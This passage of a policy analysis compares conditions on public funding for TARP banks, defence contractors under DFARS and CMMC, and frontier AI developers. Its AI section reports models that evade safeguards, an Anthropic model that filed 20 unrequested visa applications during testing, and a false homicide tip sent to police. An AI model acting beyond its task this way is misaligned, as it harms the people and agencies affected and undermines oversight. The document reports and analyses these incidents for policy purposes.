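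Among the approved banks, no measure of the chief executive's pay predicted which ones accepted the money. Banks with more capital were less likely to accept, as were those followed by more stock analysts, a measure of public scrutiny in the study. Banks that called the money inexpensive were 13 percentage points more likely to apply for it. Six of the 14 banks that did not apply said they did not need more capital.

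This study included only seven refusals, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay, and it left out small banks. Still, its result makes the link between pay and refusal hard to treat as settled. The evidence that stronger banks were less likely to take the money is more consistent.

### Repayment as a way out

A bank that regretted signing could repay the money. Five of the nine banks from the October meeting, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, repaid it on 17 June 2009. Centra Financial, a small bank, repaid after only 74 days.

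Wilson and Wu (2012), in *Escaping TARP*, compared banks that left the program in 2009 with those that stayed. Banks that had paid their chief executives highly in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave early. Banks that were larger, performed better, had more capital, had fewer troubled loans, or raised private capital in 2009 were also significantly more likely to do so. Fifty-two listed banks left in 2009, according to *Research on Bank Bailouts and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Wilson's list of his own papers. That was about a fifth of the listed banks in the program.

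The same page has an earlier summary of the study with a different result on pay. In that summary, banks that left paid their chief executives more on average, but the difference was no longer significant once Wilson and Wu controlled for the banks' other characteristics. The published version reports a significant link. Because the result changed so much between versions, it is weak evidence that banks left because of pay. The finding that healthier banks left sooner appears in both versions.

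Bankers also had other reasons to repay. A May 2009 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance listed the chance to buy back warrants while they were cheap and to reduce government influence over management. Regulators had to be consulted before a bank could leave the program, so early exit partly reflects which banks regulators considered strong enough.

Regulators eased the repayment requirements for Bank of America, Wells Fargo and PNC, according to an audit by the program's inspector general reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators bent TARP rules*. The banks had pushed for this partly to escape the pay limits. By agreeing, the government missed a chance to make them strengthen their finances further, which had been the purpose of the rescue.

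### Did personal terms weigh more than their cost to the bank?

A pay limit might lead an executive to advise the board to refuse capital, even if shareholders would be better off with it. For example, if an executive had a salary of $600,000 and a cash bonus of $1.4 million, the 2009 rules would have limited the bonus to $300,000 in stock, assuming the salary stayed the same. The executive would lose $1.1 million a year, and the bank would save that amount.

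The bank could avoid much of this by raising salaries, since Congress had not capped them. A salary of about $1.33 million and $670,000 in stock would restore the $2 million total. The limits could also hurt the bank if good managers left. Cadman and colleagues found higher executive turnover at banks that took the money, and several large firms told the inspector general that they had lost executives because of the restrictions. A board might therefore have refused the money to protect the bank as well as its executives' pay.

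The rule on missed dividends provides better evidence. *The Carrot and the Stick* found a sharp break at five missed payments, just before Treasury gained the right to appoint directors. Poor health might explain why banks missed payments, but not why so many stopped missing them at five. When Treasury did appoint directors, the banks performed better, their market value rose and their chief executives earned less. On average, then, shareholders seem to have gained from a condition that managers worked to avoid. This supports the idea that executives can give more weight to how terms affect them personally than to what those terms cost the firm. However, the evidence comes from banks that had already taken the money, and managers may have disliked losing control as much as losing pay.

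Lawson and Kulam report that two former Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Tim Massad, believed the stricter rules were hardest on small banks, because they applied to staff well below the top executives who were not highly paid. This may have led some small banks to stay out or repay early. Later, 137 participants moved about $2.2 billion into the Small Business Lending Fund, which did not carry the TARP pay limits. The fund also charged lower dividends to banks that increased their lending to small businesses, so the move does not show how much the pay limits mattered.

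### Fear of further changes

In February 2009 the TARP inspector general's office (SIGTARP, 2009) sent a survey to 364 institutions that had signed TARP agreements by the end of January. Congress changed the rules while the institutions were preparing their answers. Some complained about the changing requirements, and some worried that future rules would apply to pay they had already awarded. Others said they would wait for Treasury's regulations and then comply.

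These answers show that the fear was real, but everyone surveyed had already taken the money. The studies of refusal do not isolate the effect of that fear either. Listed banks had to apply by 14 November 2008, and the large banks in the earnings-call study usually had about a month after approval to decide. Most of those large banks decided before Congress acted, so their decisions could have reflected at most a suspicion that the terms would change.

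Participation after the change suggests that the fear did not keep most interested banks away. Of the program's eventual 707 participants, at least 340 joined after the end of January, most of them presumably after the new law. They were mainly smaller institutions, some of which had not been eligible earlier. These totals do not show how many others gave up because Congress had shown that it would rewrite a signed deal.

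The 2009 exits don't settle the question either. Congress tightened the pay limits and made repayment easier in the same act, and private investors became more willing to supply capital later that year. A bank that left in June might have done so to escape the current rules, to avoid new ones, or because it no longer needed the money.

### How a bank in a crisis differs from a company offered security money

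A bank that ran short of capital in 2008 could fail within days if depositors and lenders lost confidence. A company considering better locks or servers can usually postpone the work, pay for part of it, or use its own funds. The company can therefore refuse public money more easily, so the refusal rate for security money may be higher than the 13 percent among approved banks.

Other differences, however, suggest that banks had more reason to refuse than recipients of security grants do. Taking rescue money could make a bank look weak, while a security grant need not suggest financial trouble. The pay limits also threatened the income of the people who decided whether to accept. Most security conditions affect those people less directly, through extra work or restrictions on the business.

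Banks were also used to government examiners inspecting their books, so the program's reporting terms were less of a change for them than similar terms might be for a lightly regulated company. A bank could also end the pay limits by repaying Treasury, whereas under the ordinary grant rules some of a recipient's duties continue after the award ends.

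## Defence contracts: incident reports, forensic access and outside assessments

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, buys from about 200,000 private companies. Many of them keep unclassified but sensitive military data, such as engineering drawings, on their own computers. For years the department has required these companies to protect the data, report break-ins within 72 hours and give its investigators access for forensic analysis. More recently it tried to make many of them pass an outside security assessment, but it suspended that requirement in July 2026. Incident reports, government access and outside assessments are also the conditions proposed most often for frontier AI developers.

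### The contract clause, step by step

The duties come from a standard clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's additions to the federal purchasing rules. The clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), applies to any unclassified company system that holds "covered defense information", meaning controlled data that the department supplied and marked, or that the contractor produced or collected for the contract. It does not cover a separate system that holds only the company's own commercial secrets.

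The contractor must protect covered systems with the controls in NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of 110 requirements such as staff training, two-factor login and monitoring. The clause requires the version current when the department invites bids, but a standing exception keeps contractors on Revision 2, according to ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*. A contractor can ask the department's chief information officer to waive a control that does not apply, or to accept an equally effective substitute. Any cloud company that stores the data for the contractor must meet a federal cloud security standard and accept the same reporting and forensic duties.

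Suppose a 40-person firm that makes drone parts discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an intruder has used a stolen password to reach a server that holds drawings. It has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report to the department. Before then it has to look for evidence that the intruder reached defence data, identify the affected computers and accounts, and check any other systems on its network that the intruder may have entered. The firm must report even without proof that data was taken, because the clause counts a "potentially adverse effect" as an incident. Filing the report requires a department-approved digital certificate, and a firm without one will lose some of its 72 hours getting it.

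If the firm isolates malicious software, it must send a copy to the department's Cyber Crime Center. It must also preserve images (exact copies) of the affected systems and the relevant network records for at least 90 days after it reports, which gives the department time to request them or decline. If the department chooses to assess the damage, the firm must hand the material over.

The department can also demand access to any further information or equipment "necessary to conduct a forensic analysis". The clause does not list what this includes, set a deadline for the request or give the contractor a way to object. "Necessary" is about as vague a limit as the one in the grant rules, which let agencies inspect records "pertinent" to an award. But forensic access depends on an incident, so a contractor with none to report does not have to let investigators in under this clause.

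The government must guard against unauthorised release of the trade secrets, commercial information and identifying details that contractors hand over. When sharing information, it must try to leave out whatever the recipient does not need. Contractors are supposed to mark this information as far as they can. The department may still share it with organisations that the incident could affect, people helping to respond, law enforcement and counterintelligence agencies, and support contractors bound by their own confidentiality clause. It may also share it for national security purposes, which is a broad category.

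The incident report is less protected than the disk images. The clause treats the report as information created for the department, which may release it for any lawful government purpose, subject to other legal limits. A careful company would therefore include the required facts and leave out unrelated trade secrets.

The contractor must copy the clause into any subcontract that involves covered defence information. A subcontractor reports an incident directly to the department and gives the incident number to the company that hired it. The clause does not entitle that company to read the subcontractor's report.

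### Why the department wanted outside assessors

For most of this time, contractors reported their own compliance with the 110 controls to the department. The department's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not apply the controls consistently. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation. That result is worrying, although ten contractors are too few to estimate a rate for the whole industry.

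The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to close this gap. The department announced it in 2019, simplified it in 2021 after complaints about cost, and began writing it into contracts on 10 November 2025. It mostly checks whether contractors meet requirements they already had, and only Level 3 adds controls. The table draws on GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (March 2026) and on CSIS.

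| Level | Data the company handles | Security requirements | Who assesses | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary non-public contract information | 15 | The company, every year | November 2025 |
| 2, self-assessed | Controlled information that is less sensitive | 110 | The company, every three years | November 2025 |
| 2, third-party | Controlled information related to defence | 110 | An accredited outside organisation, every three years | November 2026, now suspended |
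| 3 | Controlled information critical to major programmes | 134 | Government assessors, every three years | November 2027, now suspended |

Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. The department planned to apply the programme to all relevant contracts from November 2028.

A third-party assessment is a check by an accredited body that is neither the company nor the government. The assessors read policies and technical records, interview staff and test selected controls. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, argued in its comments on the draft rule that independent, in-person audits were a "fundamental necessity" for enforcing the contract clause. Several agencies had already assessed MITRE's own systems.

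### $102,000 or $594,000

The Pentagon estimated that an initial third-party assessment at CMMC Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000. Only $31,000 of that would go to the assessor, and the rest would cover the company's own preparation, paperwork and staff time. Across all types of assessment, GAO reported Pentagon estimates from $4,042 to $117,768.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms, estimated much higher total costs, which could reach $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself (SBA, 2026). SBA's Office of Advocacy had already told the Pentagon that it was underestimating the costs.

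Much of the disagreement is about which costs to count. The Pentagon left out security controls, such as new login systems, encryption and security staff, because contractors handling this data have been required to have them since 2017. It therefore counted only the assessment as an added cost of CMMC. This makes sense for judging the new rule, but a machine shop that has never done defence work has to pay for the controls too, so the larger figure is closer to the cost it will consider when deciding whether to bid.

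SBA's own estimates also suggest that outside assessors account for the smaller part of the cost. A firm that assesses itself pays nearly $390,000, about two-thirds as much as one that hires an assessor. If the two kinds of firm start from similar positions, dropping the outside assessment would save roughly $205,000.

### How taxpayers end up paying

Contractors can recover some compliance costs from the government. In Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025), Pentagon official Bostjanick said contractors could include these costs in their rates. She expected them to "pass it on to the government" and was warning programme managers to budget for it. Contract prices often don't list these costs separately.

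How much of its security spending a company recovers depends on its contracts. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the company's allowable costs, including a share of overhead. Suppose a company spends $300,000 on security that protects its whole business, and half of that business is cost-reimbursement defence work. It could expect to charge the government about $150,000, if auditors accept the costs. Under a fixed-price contract, the company must estimate the cost and include it in its bid, so a competitor that installed the same controls years ago can bid lower.

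Many firms are absorbing the cost of certification because they fear raising their bids, according to Defense Daily's *New cybersecurity certification for defense contractors gets underway*. Industry groups asked the Pentagon to state that it would reimburse the cost of repeat assessments, but the Pentagon declined, according to CSIS.

The timing is worst for new suppliers, which have to buy the controls before they can win the contract that would help pay for them. Carriers replacing Huawei equipment also spent their own money first, but they had allocations from the FCC, while a new defence supplier may not win a contract. CSIS suggested ten-year federal loans, with forgiveness tied to performance targets. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can pay for CMMC compliance.

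### Are companies leaving defence work?

When the Pentagon suspended the third-party requirement, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) stated that data, including reports from SBA, had "confirmed" that CMMC was forcing innovative companies out. The public evidence is weaker than that, because SBA's announcement said that many firms had left or considered leaving but gave no number and did not separate the two groups. SBA had gathered complaints on a tour of manufacturers and through a hotline for reporting red tape. This is a good way to learn what frustrates small businesses, but hotline callers are not a representative sample of defence suppliers.

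The GAO review is more careful, but it was not designed to count how many businesses leave defence contracting. Its staff read planning documents and interviewed Pentagon officials and industry representatives between December 2024 and March 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*, GAO found that the standards might be too difficult and costly for some small businesses, forcing them to leave.

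Three aerospace companies, two American and one Canadian, told Reuters reporters Lampert and Stone that each had a handful of suppliers that refused to meet the stricter requirements, such as the audit. An official at the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, said some firms that also sell to commercial customers were reconsidering defence work. She blamed the accumulation of regulations, not CMMC alone.

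GAO found in 2021 that the number of small businesses receiving Defense Department contracts had fallen by 43 percent between 2011 and 2020, before CMMC applied to anyone. Some firms would therefore have left in 2026 under any security rules. A convincing study would compare suppliers that faced the third-party requirement with similar ones that did not, but nobody seems to have published one. Because the requirement was suspended before it took general effect, the comparison may never be possible.

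The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that some suppliers have refused the assessment and that those with many commercial customers find it easiest to refuse. Stronger banks similarly found it easier to decline or repay rescue money.

### The 2026 suspension

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon halted the third-party phase, four months before it was due to begin. Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies gave two main reasons: future phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year, and only about 100 approved organisations were available to assess more than 100,000 companies. Each organisation would have to complete over 300 assessments a year to assess them all in three years.

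The shortage was real, but the size of the queue is open to question. SBA put the number of small businesses affected at more than 120,000. The Pentagon had expected most small firms to need only Level 1, which involves no outside assessor. Small firms make up about three-quarters of the 200,000 suppliers, so fewer than 75,000 small firms would need a higher level if the Pentagon was right. The gap may be partly due to large contractors demanding Level 2 from suppliers that do not handle controlled data, in case the contractors need to share some with them later. The small supplier pays for this, which CSIS described as a kind of insurance for the large contractor.

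The suspension also removed third-party and government certification requirements from active contracts and invitations to bid, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) explains. The suspension did not change the contract clause, so companies must still apply the 110 controls, assess themselves and report incidents, and the department can still send its own assessors to selected firms.

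A reform task force first met on 16 July, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). The department asked companies what drove their costs and which controls reduced risk in practice. It received over 1,100 responses totalling more than 10,000 pages, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). Davies said more than half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform. Companies chose whether to respond, and some responses came from groups, so that share does not measure opinion across the industry.

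Besides cost, the main complaint was about how the government labels controlled information. Program offices mark it inconsistently, so a supplier may not know which files count, or may have to secure its whole network because of a few badly marked drawings. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, asked the Pentagon to improve execution and not "postpone or weaken the requirements", according to Secureframe (2026), a compliance software company. Universities wanted more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts, according to *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026), written for their technology association.

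Some of the objections to the pause came from people with a stake in the programme. The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits assessors, defended CMMC's market-based approach but supported reducing duplicate paperwork. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who had helped create CMMC, opposed loosening the standard. Assessors raised the harder question of how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors followed the rules.

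Davies conceded that this was unresolved. She replied more broadly that an assessment every three years records a company's defences on one day, while attackers change their methods constantly. She wanted continuous checks, and she pointed out that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a factory's machines running during an attack. Both points are fair, but they are arguments for more checking, and the suspension's immediate effect is to reduce it.

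In July, Davies and Michael Duffey, the department's acquisition chief, declined to rule out cancelling the programme. *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by 27 October. The original start date of 10 November has since passed, apparently without a restart.

### Two expensive scores

Without outside assessors, the department relies more on the threat of a False Claims Act case. Two settlements from 2025 show what a company risks.

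In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported to the department a score of 104 for the 110 controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score it had reported until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that the company would pay $4.6 million to settle these and related allegations. The settlement is nearly eight times the SBA's highest estimate of what a small firm would spend on compliance and an outside assessment.

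The second case involved a much larger company. In May 2025 Raytheon, its parent RTX and the Nightwing Group, which had bought the business in question, agreed to pay $8.4 million. The government alleged that Raytheon had used an internal system without the required controls on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts between 2015 and 2021. A former Raytheon engineering director had brought the case and received about $1.5 million of the settlement.

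The 246-point gap between MORSECORP's two scores is the best argument for outside assessment in either case. An honest company could also misjudge its own defences. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, August 2026) reported on surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which sell compliance products or services and so have an interest in finding contractors unprepared. But if contractors really are growing more confident without better evidence, more of them will sign statements they could not defend in court.

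### Section 1513: the same rules for AI suppliers

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to extend this system to AI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of physical and cyber security standards for the AI systems the department acquires, and then to make contractors follow it by changing the DFARS or taking similar action. The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering and theft, and should build on existing rules, including CMMC, as far as possible.

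The existing clause protects the government's information on a contractor's computers. Section 1513 also protects the contractor's product, covering an acquired system's source code, model weights, training data and development methods. If the Pentagon buys access to a model that the developer also sells to the public, the weights may be the same, so a condition on the defence contract could govern how the company guards its main commercial asset.

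The requirements could also be far stricter than the 110 controls. The top tier, for the most capable models, must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for purposes such as intelligence and military command. The law does not use RAND's security levels, but this tier probably corresponds to SL4 or SL5. The law applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI under "a contract or other agreement", which is broad enough to include other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most purchasing rules.

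Developers have some grounds for negotiation. The requirements must be proportionate to the risk and narrowly tailored, and the Secretary has to weigh their benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The plan must also identify "funding mechanisms", but the section provides no money, which leaves developers to recover security costs through the contract price. If 95 percent of a model's revenue comes from customers other than the Pentagon, the usual way of sharing overhead would assign most of the security bill to those customers. The Pentagon would then be setting terms for a system while paying a small part of the cost of protecting it. A developer could still negotiate a price that covered more of that cost.

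The law set no deadline for the framework but required a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes. As of early December, neither the framework nor any update appears to have been made public. Four weeks after the update was due, the Pentagon suspended much of CMMC, the programme that the framework is supposed to extend. In January, the law firm Freshfields had said in *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) that the department was unlikely to abandon CMMC, and predicted that AI suppliers would face similar false-claims cases. It may still prove right about both, but a developer cannot currently tell which assessment it would have to pass or who would carry it out.

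### The October 2026 Senate bill

A newer proposal, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, would start with reporting. Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) introduced the bill, which would apply to AI contractors with Pentagon contracts worth $100 million or more, subject to other criteria, according to Vincent (2026), *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Four frontier AI companies received contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025, so the threshold seems aimed at companies like these. One of them, Anthropic, has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models.

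The bill would keep the 72-hour deadline for reporting national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights. Companies would have seven days to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour, counted from when they discover that the issue is material. This gives them some room to decide when the reporting period starts, whereas under the existing clause it starts when the company discovers the incident.

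Developers would also have to make disclosures when nothing had gone wrong. They would describe their security practices, report who has access to the weights and to training, and disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete. That certification may be harder to give than any single incident report for a company whose staff and models change every week. A knowingly false certification could lead to a false-claims case.

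Banks told Vincent that the Pentagon needed this information to stop insider threats. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was moving towards deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". The bill's security advice would be voluntary, so a developer could report weak controls on its model weights without breaching that part of the law, but its customer would then know about them.

House proposals from earlier in the year were milder. In June, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered an amendment to the annual defence bill that also called for guidance on vetting staff and limiting access. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) expressly made the guidance optional for contractors and did not require them to report incidents.

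A House subcommittee's draft of the same defence bill proposed a Pentagon programme to collect reports of AI failures and vulnerabilities. A person who reported in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". The law firm Wiley suggested in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that companies might still hesitate to show the government unfinished models if this exposed them to broad reporting of the models' flaws. The Pentagon could then receive more incident reports about finished products but see less of what developers were building.

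## Terms agreed with and proposed for AI developers: access, incident reports and audits

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have paid a frontier AI developer specifically to harden its security. The Pentagon's contracts with several developers pay for the use of models, though the price may cover some of the developers' security costs. Even so, developers have accepted several of the terms that a security grant would probably carry. They let government staff test their models, and six companies have promised to hire outside auditors. State laws already require developers to report the most serious incidents.

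President Trump signed the main federal order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions grants only once. It directs the White House budget office to look for existing grant money for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection", meaning tools that find flaws in software. An AI company might win a grant to build such a tool, but the provision does not cover protecting the company's own model weights.

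The government has offered companies support other than money. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed three days after the order, directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and most advanced AI. The help includes threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, assistance with vetting staff and shared research, and companies can decline it, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. This help can give officials access even when access is not a written condition, because they learn where a company is weak from a joint attack exercise and who works there from helping with vetting.

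In-kind support also offers limited protection. Government Executive (2026) reported that one concern in the memorandum is distillation, in which someone queries a model repeatedly to build another that imitates it. Stronger doors and background checks do little to stop someone who can do this with ordinary customer access.

The state laws described below are binding. The testing agreements and a September 2026 White House accord are voluntary, and the plans from RAND and other researchers are proposals.

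### Testing a model before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST, tests AI models for risks to national security. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five.

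By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet available to the public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A finished model refuses many requests for help with, say, breaking into a power company's network, so testing it mainly measures how well it refuses. Testing a version without refusals shows what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards or stolen the weights. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

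NIST's announcement mentions no payment by either side. The companies get one main point of contact in government and findings they can use to improve their products. A security grant that required testing on the same terms would add almost no burden for these five companies. The burden would be greater for a developer outside the group, such as Meta, which would have to set up the process and share unreleased models for the first time. It would also be greater if the grant gave the government rights the announcement does not mention, such as the right to delay a release or publish the results.

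The June order created a separate, voluntary review for models that are unusually good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

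How much the government's review costs a developer depends on the developer's own schedule. Suppose a developer plans to give banks and hospitals early access on 1 March. If the model is ready on 30 January and the company would spend February testing it anyway, the government can review it during that month without delaying the release. If the company would otherwise have released the model at once, it could lose a month of sales to a rival that did not volunteer.

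The administration had earlier considered a longer review of 90 days, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) recounts that Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. If those reports are right, the industry got the terms loosened before any developer had to accept or refuse them. Chipmakers did much the same with the draft guardrails.

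It is unclear how free developers are to decline. The Mondaq commentary argued that participation could become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk reputational damage and closer national security scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that knows the government can do this may volunteer even if it dislikes the terms, so a high participation rate would be weak evidence that the terms are attractive.

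Outsiders cannot judge the detailed terms. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these reviews, but it did not release the document or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order promises to protect confidential information and intellectual property, but a company that has not seen the framework cannot tell how strong that protection is.

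### Attacking the network, and inspecting it afterwards

Testing a model shows what it can do, but finding out whether a spy could copy it requires attacking the company that holds it. In a government attack test, officials try to break in with the company's permission and then report how they did it. The joint exercises in the June memorandum could include such tests, though there is no public sign of a regular programme for AI developers.

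The most detailed proposal is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher who co-wrote the report that defined the five security levels. He proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly live exercises against strategically important AI systems. The attackers would use software flaws unknown to the software's makers, enter buildings, deceive staff and sometimes start with a real employee's login. Companies would have to fix critical findings quickly.

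Developers can already buy attack tests from private firms. Nevo argues for using the government because commercial testers cannot reproduce the methods of a leading state. This is a good reason to want the tests, but the government's skill also makes them risky to accept. The company would be giving intelligence agencies practice at breaking into it and a list of its weaknesses.

If the NSA gets into a developer's network through a software flaw that nobody else knows about, the company cannot fix the flaw unless the agency discloses it. If the agency does, it could lose a tool it uses against foreign targets. Nevo's plan requires rapid fixes but does not specify whether fixing the flaw or keeping the tool takes priority.

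Inspection after an incident is the least developed of the three kinds of access. If an AI developer had to hand over exact copies of affected systems, as defence contractors do, those copies could include the model weights that the requirement is meant to help protect. The developer would have good reason to insist that investigators work on its premises, or that it remove the weights from anything it hands over. None of the public proposals covered here resolves this.

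### Incident reports that the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027.

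For a developer covered by New York's law, a grant with a 72-hour deadline would add little if it used the same definition of an incident. A broader definition would add more of a burden. California's SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an intruder copied a developer's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under that part of SB 53. It would have to report it under a funding condition like the one in the October 2026 Senate bill on defence contractors, which covers the theft itself. Filling in the form would take little work, but the company would also have to tell a government customer about a failure it might have preferred to investigate privately first.

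The laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework. California's law, SB 53, requires the framework to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff. It does not set a minimum level of protection, so a company can comply by publishing and following a fairly modest plan. A grant that required only a published plan would therefore add almost nothing in California, but one that required SL4 could add a great deal.

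Since October 2026 the White House has asked for more than the states do. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications during testing, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them, and an official there said its systems had not been hacked. Separately, police in Philadelphia received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model.

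The next day the administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, calling this "not optional". The statement did not define an incident or set a penalty for failing to disclose one, and a press statement cannot create a legal duty by itself. Anthropic had found the problem in late September, so at least a week passed before it told the department. That would miss a 72-hour deadline, but 20 unprocessed visa forms probably would not meet California's definition.

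"Incidents involving their models" could cover anything from stolen weights to a chatbot that fills in the wrong form. If a grant used wording this broad, a developer whose models carry out millions of tasks could never safely certify that it had reported everything. A company deciding whether to sign a funding agreement might find a narrower list of reportable incidents easier to accept, even if the deadline were shorter.

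### Auditors hired, audits not yet scheduled

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The requirement starts in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Some companies have promised to move sooner. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord has four points and focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Its commitments are "morally binding", according to the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

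The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to some with the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
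| End of January 2027 | Put minimum in-house standards for those controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check its compliance |

The companies have not agreed on a date for finishing the audits, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before its auditor had examined anything.

A safety auditor might check whether a company tested its model for dangerous abilities and acted on the results, while a security auditor would try to find out whether an intruder or a disloyal employee could take the weights. The two audits overlap, but a company could do well on the safety audit and badly on the security audit. A security grant that required a third-party assessment would add less for the six signatories than for a company starting from nothing, since they will already have an auditor. They would still have to pay for the security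 assessment if the existing audit did not cover it.

The accord covers only six companies, so finding enough assessors should be easier than it was for defence contractors. Ensuring that the assessors are independent may be harder than finding enough of them, because few firms understand how to protect frontier models and some of those firms already sell testing to the developers.

### RAND's four models

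Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, compared ways to get developers to adopt stronger security. They studied seven sets of security rules in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. The table summarizes their four models. The last two columns give their ratings, with the burden scale reversed so that "high" means a heavy burden on the industry.

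| Model | What a developer gets | What it has to do | Security | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by law | No extra benefit; the rules are compulsory | Submit a security plan, quarterly risk reports and incident reports; accept inspections and government attack tests | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Permission to sell to federal agencies | Pass an outside assessment, scan for weaknesses, report incidents | Medium | Medium |
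| Certification run by the industry | A place on a public register | Much the same, under rules that developers help write | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Threat intelligence, staff vetting and attack tests | Whatever it agrees to | Low | Low |

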